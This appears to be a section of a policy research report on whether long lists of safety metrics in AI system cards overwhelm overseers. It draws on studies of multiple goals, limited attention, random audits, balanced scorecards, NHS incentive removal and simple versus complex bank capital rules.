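People who must improve on many measures at once face a related problem. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, studied it by simulating an organisation that makes 24 yes-or-no decisions and has between one and eight goals. Each decision affects every goal by a random amount, so the goals are only weakly correlated. In each period a manager tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if it improves at least one goal and worsens none. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran the simulation 250 times, for 250 periods each.

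With one goal, average performance rose from 0.5 to about 0.66. With two, it reached 0.58, and with eight it did not improve, a result the researchers call a performance freeze.

Simple arithmetic reproduces these figures for the version in which decisions don't affect one another. The manager can make a change only if it hurts no goal. A change is equally likely to help or hurt each goal, so the manager can make it with probability 1/2 with one goal, 1/4 with two and 1/256 with eight. With eight goals and only 24 decisions to try, the manager usually can't change anything. Each change made raises a decision's contribution by 1/3 on average, so final performance with G goals is about 0.5 + 1/(3 × 2^G), which is 0.667, 0.583 and 0.501 for one, two and eight goals.

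Ethiraj and Levinthal then tried three ways of giving managers less to consider, in organisations where decisions did affect one another. Managers could pursue a single goal throughout, each department could take its own goal or pair of goals, or the whole organisation could pursue one goal at a time and switch periodically. All three ended the freeze. With four goals they worked about equally well, and with eight, dividing the goals among departments worked best. Performance fell sharply after a switch, and very frequent switches left too little time for progress. When the goals conflicted, though, switching between them did better than sticking to one.

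The freeze depends heavily on the veto. Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that the problem becomes trivial if managers can add up a change's effects across goals and accept a small loss on one for a large gain on another. They cite much psychological research to argue that people can't do this well, but an AI company can at least write down some of the trade-offs it will accept.

The effect of a veto also depends on which changes it applies to. If every safety measure can block a release, a freeze means no release, which a cautious overseer may accept. But when every measure can block a new safeguard, a freeze leaves the old weaknesses in place. For example, a stricter biology filter might reduce weapons risk but refuse more legitimate research, so a company that accepted no loss on any measure would never adopt it. The remedies also carry risks when the goals are safety goals. The simulation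 scores success as the average across goals, which, like any composite score, can hide a loss on one of them. That is tolerable for sales and customer satisfaction, but a regulator would not want a company to ignore biological weapons for a year while it worked on hacking. Dividing the goals among departments is the safest of the three remedies, since someone is still working on each danger.

### A reader with twenty hours

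All the calculations so far ignore the attention the overseer needs to read everything. In 1971 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) sets in its original context. He argued that information uses up its readers' attention, so an organisation has to ration that attention. *Information and Attention* (Little, 2025) recounts his test for any new unit meant to help, which is that it saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A review team that reads 300 pages and sends the board ten passes this test, while a team that adds fifty pages of its own to the 300 fails it.

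Economists have since modeled how people choose what to attend to when they cannot process all the available information. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2023) reviews many of these models. Under these assumptions alone, a longer list of metrics need not hurt anyone, because readers can skip the additions. The extra length does harm only if something makes it hard to tell which results deserve the time.

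Suppose a board member has 20 hours and needs two hours to study each result properly, so they can study ten. The model has one serious problem, which only one result reveals. Experts have picked ten results that have a 70 per cent chance of including that one. If the company publishes only those ten, the board member will find the problem 70 per cent of the time. If it publishes 40 results, in no particular order, that are certain to include the revealing one, a board member who picks ten at random will find the problem only 25 per cent of the time, even though the longer list contains more information.

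Skimming first helps somewhat. If it takes fifteen minutes to skim each result, the first pass uses half of the 20 hours and leaves enough time to study five results. If the first pass reliably narrows the results to ten suspicious ones, the board member has a 50% chance of finding the problem. With 80 results, skimming them all would take the full 20 hours, so it would be better to study ten at random, which gives a one-in-eight chance of finding the problem.

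But if the company publishes all 40 and marks the experts' ten, the board member's chance of finding the problem returns to 70 per cent, and other people can still read the rest. Four readers who split the list between them will find the problem every time. The harm in this example comes from losing the experts' guidance, and marking their ten restores it without deleting the other 30 results. A short list also doesn't help if nobody chose it well. Ten results picked at random from the 40 would include the problem only 25 per cent of the time, the same as reading ten at random from the full list.

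Companies can also influence where readers look. Persson (2013), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, models a decision-maker with limited attention who learns from experts with a stake in the decision. In one version, many experts compete for notice. At first, more proposals help by widening the choice. As proposals become easier to make, weaker ones arrive, until screening them is no longer worthwhile and the decision-maker picks at random. This happens because each expert ignores the harm to the others, even though none of them is hiding anything. Separate teams at an AI company could produce the same result if each added a few worthwhile pages to a system card.

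In another version of the model, a single expert wants the decision-maker to go ahead with something she already favours. Closer study could only turn her against it, so the expert would prefer that she didn't look. If the law requires the expert to disclose an awkward fact, the best strategy is to surround it with irrelevant ones. A board that already leans towards release is in much the same position as this decision-maker, although the model shows only that the incentive exists, not that companies act on it. Persson concludes that disclosure laws may have to set the format as well as the content. Even this may fail if the product is too complicated for any reader to understand enough of it to change the decision.

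### Checking an unpredictable sample

An overseer can collect every measure on a long list but examine only a few in depth, without telling the company which ones. Holmstrom pointed out that an overseer can save money by checking a signal at random, and that a very low chance of a check is enough if the signal is precise and the penalty is high. An overseer can also wait for a bad outcome before checking, but that would be too late for catastrophic risks.

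Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, modeled when a city should keep the locations of its police secret. There are Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. Speeding is worth V per mile to a driver, and the fine is K. If drivers don't know where the police are, the expected fine on any mile is K × G/Z. Secrecy prevents all speeding if this exceeds V. If it is less than V, everybody speeds everywhere, and the city would do better to announce where the police are, which at least protects those miles. Lazear applied the same reasoning to exams, where pupils who find the material hard may learn nothing if the exam is unpredictable but will learn the listed topics if it is predictable.

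Suppose an AI company makes 40 safety claims about each model, and a regulator has the staff to check four of them thoroughly. If the regulator picks the four at random and keeps the choice secret, each claim has a one-in-ten chance of being checked. If the penalty for a false claim is fifteen times what the company gains from it, the expected penalty is one and a half times the gain, and all 40 claims will be honest. If the penalty is only five times the gain, secret checks deter nothing, while announcing the four in advance would make those four honest. The regulator can do better by announcing a pool of 19 claims and drawing the four checks from it at random. The expected penalty is then just above the gain, so all 19 will be honest. California's highway patrol did something similar over a holiday weekend in 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of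 one interstate.

Police forces use this kind of concentrated, irregular enforcement. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that random crackdowns can be part of the best monitoring strategy for a variety of police objectives, and finds support for this in Belgian traffic data. The result may not carry over to AI companies, because they are few, have lawyers and deal with the same regulators repeatedly, while drivers are numerous and face small fines.

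Penalties are the weak point. With a one-in-ten chance of a check, California's maximum of $1 million per violation deters only corner-cutting worth less than $100,000. At the same rate, the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would deter corner-cutting worth up to 0.3 per cent of turnover. Bad publicity or an order to withdraw the model would add to the deterrent in both cases. If the likely penalty is still too small, the regulator needs more inspectors or a smaller pool.

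Padding the list of claims weakens the checks. If the company in the first case doubles its claims to 80 and the regulator still checks four, the expected penalty drops to three quarters of the gain and no longer deters the company. The regulator should therefore choose the pool itself, or raise the number of checks in line with the number of claims. Sampling saves the regulator time, but the company must still keep full records for every claim because it can't know which ones the regulator will check.

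Random checks work much less well against honest mistakes, because penalties don't deter them. If one of 40 claims is flawed, each round of checks has a 10 per cent chance of finding the flaw. If the flaw persists through eight system cards, with a fresh sample each time, the chance that someone finds it rises to 57 per cent, but by then the company has released eight models. The few results that could decide whether a model is safe to release need checking every time, while the rest can be checked at random.

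## Experiments on people who judge with many measures

In the models of limited attention, an extra result does no harm as long as readers know what they can skip. Psychologists, accounting researchers and political scientists have tested how people handle many measures in practice, mostly by showing them figures about businesses or public services and asking for a judgement. Hardly any of these tasks was as long or as technical as reading a system card, so the experiments are better evidence of which mistakes overseers may make than of how often they make them.

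### Predicting which companies will fail

In 1965 the psychologists Streufert and Schroder had groups play a tactical game about invading an island, and gave them different amounts of information. As the amount grew, the groups made more decisions that built on one another, up to a point, and then made fewer. Groups whose members had scored high on tests of abstract thinking made more of these connected decisions than low-scoring groups, but both peaked at the same amount of information. If safety reviewers are similar, hiring people of greater ability would improve the reviews without raising the amount that each reviewer can usefully read. However, Streufert and Schroder measured performance by counting connected decisions, which can still be bad decisions.

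Accounting researchers later used a task with a right answer. Participants typically see financial indicators for several companies and predict which ones went bankrupt. Like someone reading a system card, they have to turn several imperfect indicators into a yes-or-no verdict. But the indicators are familiar, and participants don't have to wonder whether a company behaved differently because someone was measuring it.

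Hwang, Lin and Lin (1999), in *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, pooled 31 of these experiments from 18 studies. They distinguished between adding more kinds of item, such as a measure of debt alongside a measure of profit, and adding more items of the same kind, such as the same profit measure for earlier years. Either could make predictions less accurate. In AI oversight, a third set of virology questions would be another item of the same kind, while a first count of the traffic passing through a company's biology filters would be a new kind. The theory favours the new kind because it carries new information, but Hwang and colleagues' result suggests that it can also make readers' predictions less accurate.

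Results from single experiments are more mixed. In 1980 Casey found that loan officers predicted better when they had balance sheets and income statements as well as financial ratios, but adding the notes to the accounts brought no further gain. Belkaoui found in 1984 that adding largely redundant ratios improved accuracy, whereas Rakoto found in 2005 that redundant financial statements reduced it. Lin and Hwang (2000), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of task properties on business failure prediction*, reported that accuracy ranged from 41 to 93 per cent across studies and depended on every task feature they examined. These findings can't be used to set a maximum number of AI evaluations.

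The most consistent finding, from five accounting experiments between 1983 and 2020, is that people use a smaller share of the information when they get more of it. That is harmless if they drop the least useful items. But in Chewning and Harrell's 1990 experiment, some participants used fewer indicators in total when the list grew from six to eight, and they did not notice. Hirsch and Volnhals found in 2012 that people felt more overloaded when the number of items rose from too few to the best number, but not significantly more when it rose further. So a board that says it can cope with a 300-page card may be mistaken, and asking its members whether they feel overloaded is a poor way to check.

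Some of these experiments also provide evidence about remedies. When Tuttle and Burton (1999) asked people to apply a specified rule to the items, longer lists did not make their judgements less accurate, which supports writing down in advance how evaluations will count towards a verdict. Merging detailed figures into totals or averages helped in some experiments, hurt in some, and made no significant difference in others, so a composite score may fail to help readers even when it hides nothing important. Sharing the work may help, since Stocks and Harrell (1995) found that groups used more items as the list grew while individuals did not. However, an earlier experiment by Iselin found that groups coped no better.

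### When only one test covers a risk

The best-known evidence on which items people drop comes from research on the balanced scorecard, a set of measures covering a business unit's finances, customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. Each unit picks some measures to fit its own strategy, so two units' scorecards overlap only in part. In *The Balanced Scorecard* (2000), Lipe and Salterio tested what evaluators do with the measures that the units don't share.

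The participants in the experiment were 58 MBA students, according to a summary by Taylor (2004), though people often cite it as a study of managers. The students rated the managers of two divisions of a clothing company after seeing each division's strategy, targets and results. The researchers varied whether the good results were on measures that both divisions used or on measures that only one used. Good results on the shared measures raised a manager's rating, but those on the unique measures had no similar effect, even though the divisions had chosen those measures to match their strategies.

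A regulator comparing two companies' safety reports could make the same mistake. Only Google's safety framework has a threshold for manipulation, so a worrying result against that threshold might have no direct counterpart in Anthropic's or OpenAI's reports, and a reader ranking the three companies might give it little weight. The same could happen with successive reports from one company, because a test for a newly recognised danger has no earlier results to compare with, unlike tests that recur from report to report. In both cases, a test might not influence readers even if it is the only one that covers a risk.

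The comparison with AI has limits. One measure among many should not count for much in a manager's overall rating, whereas a single bad result on biological weapons may be reason enough to delay a release. Specialists who read system cards also know the tests far better than the students in these experiments knew the fictional clothing company, so the danger is greatest for occasional readers. A rule such as "act if any one test fails" reduces it because nobody has to weigh the unique result against the shared ones.

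Later experiments mostly agree with Lipe and Salterio. Kang and Fredin (2012), in *The balanced scorecard*, described their study as one of many to find the bias. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, found instead that evaluators used both types of measure.

Researchers have also looked for ways to correct the bias. Kang and Fredin gave evaluators feedback on why all the measures mattered. Libby and colleagues, in *The Balanced Scorecard* (2004), tested making evaluators justify their ratings to a superior and having a third party vouch for the data, both of which AI regulators could copy. Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in *The Balanced Scorecard* (2004), found that evaluators who learned how certain measures were linked to a unit's strategy gave those measures more weight than the shared ones, while evaluators without that explanation gave the shared measures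 more weight. An AI company could easily apply this by stating beside each result which danger it concerns and whether any other test covers the same danger.

### Results that people would rather not see

The most direct evidence on whether long lists of measures let people pick convenient results comes from a survey of Danish city councillors. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) invited all 2,445 councillors, and 954 took part. The councillors first said how far they favoured public or private provision of services. Later they saw made-up figures for two providers and had to say which performed better.

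Answering took some arithmetic. At one school, for example, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not, while at the other the figures were 47 and 9. The second school had fewer satisfied parents, but a higher share of its parents were satisfied. When the providers were called A and B, between 73 and 77 per cent of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. When the labels were "public" and "private", councillors whose views matched the answer were right 84 to 98 per cent of the time, and those whose views clashed with it most were right 38 to 61 per cent of the time.

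All 954 councillors then compared two providers of rehabilitation after injuries or operations. They saw figures for one, three or five types of treatment, and the same provider did better on each. When the private provider was better, the gap between the councillors who most favoured private provision and those who most favoured public provision grew from 28 to 50 percentage points with more evidence. Baekgaard and colleagues had expected more evidence to make the answer harder to reject.

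| Views on provision | Correct with one set of figures | Correct with five sets |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for private | 77% | 92% |
| Strongly for public | about 49% | about 42% |

Most of the change came from councillors who liked the correct answer and became better at identifying it. The fall in accuracy among the others was small enough to be chance, and they chose between the two providers no better than a coin toss either way. When the public provider was better, the gap grew by about as much, but that increase was not statistically significant. A parallel survey of 1,006 Danish citizens found no sign that the amount of evidence mattered. Baekgaard and colleagues urge caution about the result.

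The experiment gives little support to the idea that a longer list makes readers judge worse. It suggests that extra results may do little to persuade someone who doesn't want to believe them. A board that wants to release a model may find ten alarming results hardly more convincing than two. But the councillors were answering a survey about invented providers, with nothing at stake, and the figures they saw all agreed, whereas the results in a system card often conflict.

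In *How Do Elected Officials Evaluate Performance?* (2018, with a correction in 2019), Christensen, Dahlmann and colleagues report a related experiment. They asked elected officials to evaluate schools using test scores and pupils' well-being, which gave conflicting results. The officials treated whichever goal supported their existing preference for public or private provision as more important, and could still say that they had followed the data.

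Of these experiments, this one most resembles a release decision, in which people must weigh expert ratings against automated scores without a formula. It also weakens the case for shorter lists, because two measures were enough to give the officials room to choose. An AI company that cut forty evaluations to ten would still have plenty of room to choose. Ranking the evaluations before anyone sees the results would leave much less, since outsiders could see if the ranking changed afterwards. Holding people accountable may help too. Baekgaard and colleagues point to studies in which people interpreted evidence with less bias when they had to answer for their interpretation, although most participants were students or ordinary citizens.

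### Jam, chocolates and the case against overload

The best-known evidence that more options can be worse comes from a tasting table that Iyengar and Lepper set up in an upscale grocery store in 2000. When the table held six jams, 30 per cent of the shoppers who saw it later bought one, but with 24 jams only 3 per cent did. This result is not a general law, though popular accounts often treat it as one.

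*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The smaller sets had seven options on average and the larger ones 34. On average, the larger sets made people less satisfied or less likely to choose by 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is practically zero. One of the experiments repeated the jam study with 504 shoppers in Germany and found no effect. Published papers were more likely than unpublished ones to report overload, and people who had expertise or clear preferences did better with more options.

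However, the experiments behind this average differed widely. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and identified four conditions that make overload more likely: a difficult task, a complex set of options, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and a wish to decide with little effort. After accounting for these conditions, it found a significant overall effect. A board member with one free evening to read a 300-page card may meet all four. A specialist at the EU's AI Office has an equally difficult task but is paid to put in the effort. If the office has already decided which risks it will accept, uncertainty about preferences should also matter less.

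Both analyses are only loosely relevant to safety metrics, because a release decision usually involves a few options, such as releasing the model, delaying it or adding safeguards, and the metrics are more like features of those options than additional options. Two small experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues included varied both the number of options and the number of features. When people chose among pencils that differed in one feature, offering 30 pencils instead of six made little difference to their satisfaction. When the pencils differed in six features, the larger set reduced satisfaction by 0.81 standard deviations. This fits Chernev and colleagues' point about complexity. But satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of oversight, because a regulator can be happy with a decision that overlooks a serious danger.

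### AI safety evidence and AI assistants

Researchers have begun to study how people read evidence about AI systems, but none of the three studies described here measured how the number of metrics affects the quality of safety decisions.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes closest to the work of someone who reads a system card and advises a board. AI developers and other groups read about one of two imaginary systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces or a camera that reads number plates. Some read a short card and others a more descriptive report covering the same topics. The developers then wrote an email to an ethics committee recommending the system or advising against it. But the researchers left the recommendation to each participant's judgement, so there was no right answer to score it against. The two documents also differed in level of detail, not in how many test results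 they contained.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gathers a model's evaluation results in one place, with separate views for technical and policy readers. All the policy people interviewed said their field needed clear takeaways because it had little time to piece results together. One participant called the time saved "huge". The interviews support the claim that part-time readers are short of attention, but the fact that people like a tool doesn't establish that they make better decisions with it, especially since people are so poor at noticing overload.

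AI assistants could in principle remove the reading limit, since a language model can go through eight long system cards in minutes. It is less clear whether the person using it would still catch a serious problem. *AI-Voyager* (2026) reports a small study in which people used an AI system to examine bills about AI, sometimes from several perspectives, such as a developer's or a philosopher's. The system saved participants time by raising issues they would otherwise have had to think of themselves, but they sometimes trusted its answers without checking them. One participant treated points that the system repeated as important. A regulator with the same habit would mistake agreement among ten evaluations that share a flaw for confirmation.

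Like the writer of a one-page summary, an assistant has to decide what to leave out. It could help more with narrow tasks that a person can check quickly, such as listing every evaluation in the last card that is missing from this one.

### The trial that would settle more of this

A useful trial would give regulators, auditors, board members and safety engineers realistic files on AI models and ask whether each model should be released. The researchers would plant a serious problem in only some of the files, so they could count both missed dangers and false alarms. They would randomly assign readers to one of four versions, all with the same time limit.

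| Version | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Ten results chosen by experts | Baseline |
| Repetitive | The ten, plus 30 of the same kinds | Effect of more items |
| Diverse | The ten, plus 30 of other kinds | Effect of more kinds of item |
| Marked | The diverse version, with the ten marked | Effect of guidance |

In some files the problem should appear in one of the experts' ten results, and in others only among the 30 extra results of other kinds. If it always appeared in the experts' ten, the trial would favour the short version by assuming that experts always choose well. Suppose readers of the short version catch 80 per cent of the problems it contains, while readers of the diverse version catch 50 per cent of all problems. The short version is then better only if the experts' ten include the revealing result more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Researchers would have to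 estimate that share separately, for example by checking how often past incidents would have shown up in the tests experts thought most important.

If each person read one file, the researchers would need about 93 readers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70 to 50 per cent. Detecting a fall to 60 per cent would take about 356 per version. Few regulators employ that many specialists, so the trial would need to recruit from several organisations or have each person judge several models.

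The same trial could test two other explanations. The researchers could tell half the readers at the start that they must sign their decision and defend it before a panel. If these readers caught more problems than the others in both short and long files, the trial would support naming a responsible person whatever the number of metrics. The researchers could also give half the readers an AI assistant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for trials of how AI affects human performance, which would suit this part. The researchers should put an error in some of the assistant's summaries, such as leaving out the one alarming result, and record how many readers find the error by checking the original file.

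## Comparisons of organisations with few and many targets

Companies and government agencies have specialists, managers and months of time, which the participants in those experiments lacked, so they might cope with a longer list than a single reader could. Researchers have compared firms, government agencies, medical practices and banks to find out. None of these organisations builds AI, and hardly any received their targets at random, so other differences between them may explain the results.

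### Spreading effort over more objectives

The most direct comparison is Obloj and Sengul's (2020) study of French manufacturers, *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance*, which combined data on firms' objectives and performance. Firms did better on a measure, such as market share or low costs, when they had made it an objective, but did worse on it the more other objectives they had. This pattern held for most objectives.

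Multitask theory predicts this, but a firm may still do better with several objectives than with very few. Suppose, for illustration, that pursuing one objective alone improves performance on it by 10 points, and that each added objective reduces the gain on every objective by one point. A firm with five objectives then gains only 6 points on each, but 30 in total. The total is still 30 with six objectives and falls to 10 with ten. Performance on each objective can therefore fall while the firm as a whole gains. The best number of objectives depends on the size of the gain, the size of the loss and how much each objective matters.

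Obloj and Sengul also found a benefit in pursuing two objectives at once, as a firm's performance on the two then moved together more closely. Sengul, in *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, suggests that such firms look for changes that help with both, such as a new process that improves quality without reducing efficiency. An AI company might respond the same way to two targets, one for blocking dangerous biology requests and one for answering legitimate ones. It could meet the first target alone by refusing more requests, but having both gives it a reason to build a more precise filter.

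The harm from extra objectives also varied with how firms were organised. Frequent face-to-face coordination and performance-based pay reduced it, while it was greater in firms that relied on information technology to coordinate. Sengul concludes that the firms that manage many goals well are not necessarily those with fewer goals.

The main weakness of this evidence is that firms choose their own objectives. A firm that is doing badly on everything may adopt a long list because of its troubles, and the data would then link long lists to poor performance even if the lists did no harm. By contrast, *The Impact of Organizational Goal Setting on the Industrial Munificence-goal Attainment Relationship*, a study of 277 small and medium-sized firms in four countries, found that chief executives made the most of favourable conditions in their industry when they set more goals and ranked them clearly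 by priority. However, it measured success by satisfaction with goal attainment, which is weaker evidence than sales or costs.

Evidence from the American government makes it possible to compare the number of things an agency does with the vagueness of its targets. Jung (2009), in *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, used ratings and targets that the White House budget office had collected on 97 federal agencies. Jung divided the result for each goal by its target, so an agricultural grading programme that aimed for 90 per cent accuracy and reached 88 per cent scored 0.978. The average across agencies was 0.967.

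Jung then controlled for staff numbers, budget, quality of management and other characteristics. Each additional programme was associated with a score 0.004 lower, and an agency with no concrete targets would score 0.152 lower than one with a concrete target for every goal. These two figures are not directly comparable, because adding one programme is a small change and going from no vague goals to only vague goals is a very large one. Agencies typically differed by about eight programmes and by 20 percentage points in the share of goals without concrete targets. Each of these differences predicted a score about 0.03 lower, so the study gives no reason to think that vagueness matters more than the number of programmes.

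An agency with more programmes also does not necessarily have more goals, because a single programme in Jung's data could have anywhere from one to 38 performance goals. Jung attributes the result to programmes within an agency conflicting and being hard to coordinate. If so, the problem comes from running many operations, and shortening a list of metrics would not solve it.

Agencies can raise their scores on Jung's measure of performance by aiming low. A goal without a concrete target can't be scored, so the scores of the vaguest agencies presumably rest on fewer goals. Jung also studied 767 individual programmes and found that those with vaguer goals got worse ratings from the budget office. But the office gave programmes credit in its questionnaire for having "a limited number of specific annual performance measures", so its ratings can't separate the effect of having few goals from that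 of having specific ones.

*Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* (Chun and Rainey, 2005) compared the clarity of agencies' goals with employees' answers to a government survey in 2000. Where it was unclear which goals came first, employees rated management as less effective, but their ratings of productivity, work quality and customer service did not differ significantly. Where it was unclear what the goals required or how to judge progress towards them, employees rated all four lower. Employees' opinions are weak evidence of performance, but this result suggests a regulator might gain more by making Google define a "substantial" acceleration of AI progress than by asking it to drop one of its seven thresholds.

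### What reporting costs

Metrics take time to produce even if nobody acts on them. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023) examined Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, which reported 162 quality metrics to government and independent rating organisations in 2018. The researchers interviewed the staff involved and estimated that preparing and reporting the data took 108,478 hours, about as much as 52 people work in a year at 40 hours a week. In 2022 prices, staff time cost $5.04 million and vendors charged another $0.6 million. These figures exclude work on improving care.

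The cost depended heavily on the type of metric. The 96 metrics based on insurance claims cost about $37,600 each per year, the 26 that required staff to extract information from patients' charts cost about $33,900 each, and the four electronic metrics cost about $1,900 each. At those averages, dropping ten claims-based metrics would save about $376,000 a year, while dropping all four electronic ones would save less than $8,000. The real savings could be smaller, because some of the work on claims data may be used for several metrics.

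The study advises policymakers to consider reducing the number of metrics and moving to electronic ones where possible. Its data support the second recommendation better than the first, because the researchers did not estimate any metric's benefits. A metric that costs $37,600 would be worth keeping if it prevented one fatal infection a year. The total also comes from one large hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The cost of quality metric reporting*, 97 of the 162 metrics apply to hospitals nationwide, so a hospital elsewhere might have far fewer to report.

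AI evaluations differ just as much in the staff time they need. Once a company has built an automated test, it can run the test on each new model with little extra work, whereas a two-day exercise with biologists needs new participants and graders every time. A company that wants to free skilled people for other safety work should look for the evaluations that take the most of their time and provide the least information, since removing twenty automated tests might free almost nobody. California, New York and the EU could also save some effort, without losing any information, by accepting the same incident report form.

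### What happens when indicators lose their reward

The best evidence on shortening a list of targets comes from family doctors in England. Since 2004, the National Health Service has based part of practices' pay on their results on a set of quality indicators, which at one stage numbered more than a hundred. In 2014, it stopped the payments for some indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin and colleagues, 2018) examined twelve indicators that lost payments and six that kept them. The study used the electronic records of 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients, and compared each indicator's level after the change with the level predicted from its earlier trend.

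Performance on all twelve fell within a year, as these examples show.

| Indicator | Payment after 2014 | Change in the first year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure | Stopped | −62.3 |
| Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid | Stopped | −12.1 |
| Cholesterol control in patients with heart disease | Stopped | −10.7 |
| The six other indicators | Continued | Little change |

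Part of the fall was in record-keeping. Doctors have to enter lifestyle advice by hand, so a missing entry could mean that a doctor didn't give the advice or just didn't record it. Laboratory tests are recorded automatically, so a fall in those means that practices ordered fewer. If advice fell by as much as thyroid tests, about 12 of the 62 points were a change in care and the other 50 were a change in recording.

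The true share could be much larger. Three years after the payments stopped, all twelve indicators were still down, and the Jersey Evening Post reported a 37.5 per cent fall for a blood sugar test given to people with serious mental illness. If the advice actually given fell by as much as that test, more than half of the recorded drop in advice was a drop in care. Neither test is a close match for advice, because a busy doctor can skip advice more easily than a blood test. Minchin and colleagues concluded only that the care itself had probably changed, along with the recording. They measured what practices did and recorded, so the results don't show how many patients became ill.

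The NHS did not choose the twelve indicators at random, and something else could have changed in 2014. But the results for the six indicators that kept their payments make another explanation less likely. Pulse, a magazine for doctors, listed cholesterol control in patients with diabetes among the six. That indicator showed no clinically important change over three years, while cholesterol control in patients with heart disease fell by more than ten points in one year. A general decline in testing or treatment should have affected both.

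The six retained indicators also test the idea that having fewer targets lets people concentrate on those that remain. Practices could earn money from twelve fewer indicators, but they hardly improved on these six. They may have had little room to improve, or they may have spent the time on care that no indicator covered. Still, anyone who proposes cutting a list so that effort will move to the remaining targets should have to show that it does.

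An American scheme had a similar result. When Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation, withdrew incentives for two kinds of screening in California, achievement rates fell by 3.1 per cent a year for diabetic eye disease and 1.6 per cent a year for cervical cancer. These losses exceeded the gains made while the incentives were in place. The researchers on the English study said in University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* that the size of the fall after a withdrawal would depend on the context and the kind of indicator.

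### Simple and complex rules for banks

Bank regulators have long argued about whether a crude measure can work better than a detailed one. A bank needs capital, meaning money from shareholders and retained profits, to absorb losses on its loans. The simplest measure of its safety is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. A risk-weighted ratio instead counts safer assets at less than full value. Under the international rules of 1988, for example, a mortgage counted for half as much as a loan to a company.

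Suppose two banks each have £4 of capital and £100 of loans, one to companies and the other to home buyers. Both have a leverage ratio of 4 per cent. The company lender's risk-weighted ratio is also 4 per cent, half the 8 per cent minimum. The mortgage lender's loans count as only £50, so its risk-weighted ratio is 8 per cent and it passes. The weights add useful information if mortgages are half as risky as company loans, but they hide a weak bank if the two are equally risky. In 2004, regulators replaced these broad risk categories with a far more complex system that let many banks calculate their own capital requirements from internal models.

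Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, found that simple measures, such as the leverage ratio, predicted trouble in the financial crisis better than risk-weighted measures or combinations of many indicators. Other comparisons favour simple measures less clearly. Estrella and colleagues (2000) found that the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio predicted American bank failures from 1989 to 1993 equally well over less than two years, but that the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods. Mayes and Stremmel (2014) found that the leverage ratio was slightly better at predicting failures from 1992 to 2012.

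A simulation helps to explain why detail can make a rule worse. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) tested three rules on a portfolio of company loans. The first required £8 of capital for every £100 of loans, the second used a few fixed weights based on credit ratings, and the third used banks' own estimates of how often borrowers would default. They cut default rates from 1920 to 2011 into ten-year blocks and shuffled the blocks to create many alternative histories. Regulators had designed the third rule so that losses would exceed a bank's capital only once in a thousand years. In the simulation, losses exceeded capital about ten times as often as that under the third rule, but never for the whole portfolio under the two simpler rules.

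The models went wrong because they estimated risk from the previous five years. After a period with few defaults, they set low capital requirements, just when a wave of defaults might be coming. In an example that used twenty years of data, the requirement was steadier and usually high enough, although using too long a period would make a model slow to reflect lasting change.

But the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity, because the simple rules were also much stricter. On average, the model-based rule required only about two thirds as much capital as the others. A complex rule that required 50% more capital might have prevented many of the failures. The results suggest that detailed models can justify dangerously low requirements when the data are poor, but they don't show that simple rules are better.

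This narrower claim matters for AI, where overseers have far less experience of disasters than bankers have of defaults. Estimating the right weight for each measure takes a lot of data. In a 2009 study of investment, DeMiguel and colleagues found that complex rules for dividing money among 25 assets beat an equal split only with more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data. A regulator trying to weight 25 evaluations using a handful of incidents would be in a worse position. A plain average does badly when some tests are known to be much noisier than others, but it may be the safer choice when nobody knows which tests are noisier.

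A simple rule can still use several measures. In a fast-and-frugal tree, the user answers a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order and can reach a decision after any of them. In a well-known medical example, a doctor first checks a patient's electrocardiogram for a particular sign of a heart attack, and sends the patient to intensive care if it is there. If it isn't, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main symptom, and sends the patient to an ordinary ward if it is not. Only the remaining patients need a last question about other symptoms. Aikman and colleagues found that trees like this could predict bank failure about as well as standard statistical methods that used more information. Such trees are also easier to explain. An AI company could publish one before testing a model, and outsiders could follow each step from the results to the decision.

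Prediction, however, is easier than regulation. International rules set no minimum leverage ratio before the crisis, so many banks had no reason to manipulate theirs. Under a binding minimum, every £100 of loans requires the same capital, so a bank can earn more by keeping its riskiest loans and selling the safe ones. Critics made this complaint about the broad categories in the 1988 rules, and it was one reason regulators replaced those rules. The simulation by Aikman and colleagues leaves out all gaming, including banks adjusting their own models to reduce their capital requirements.

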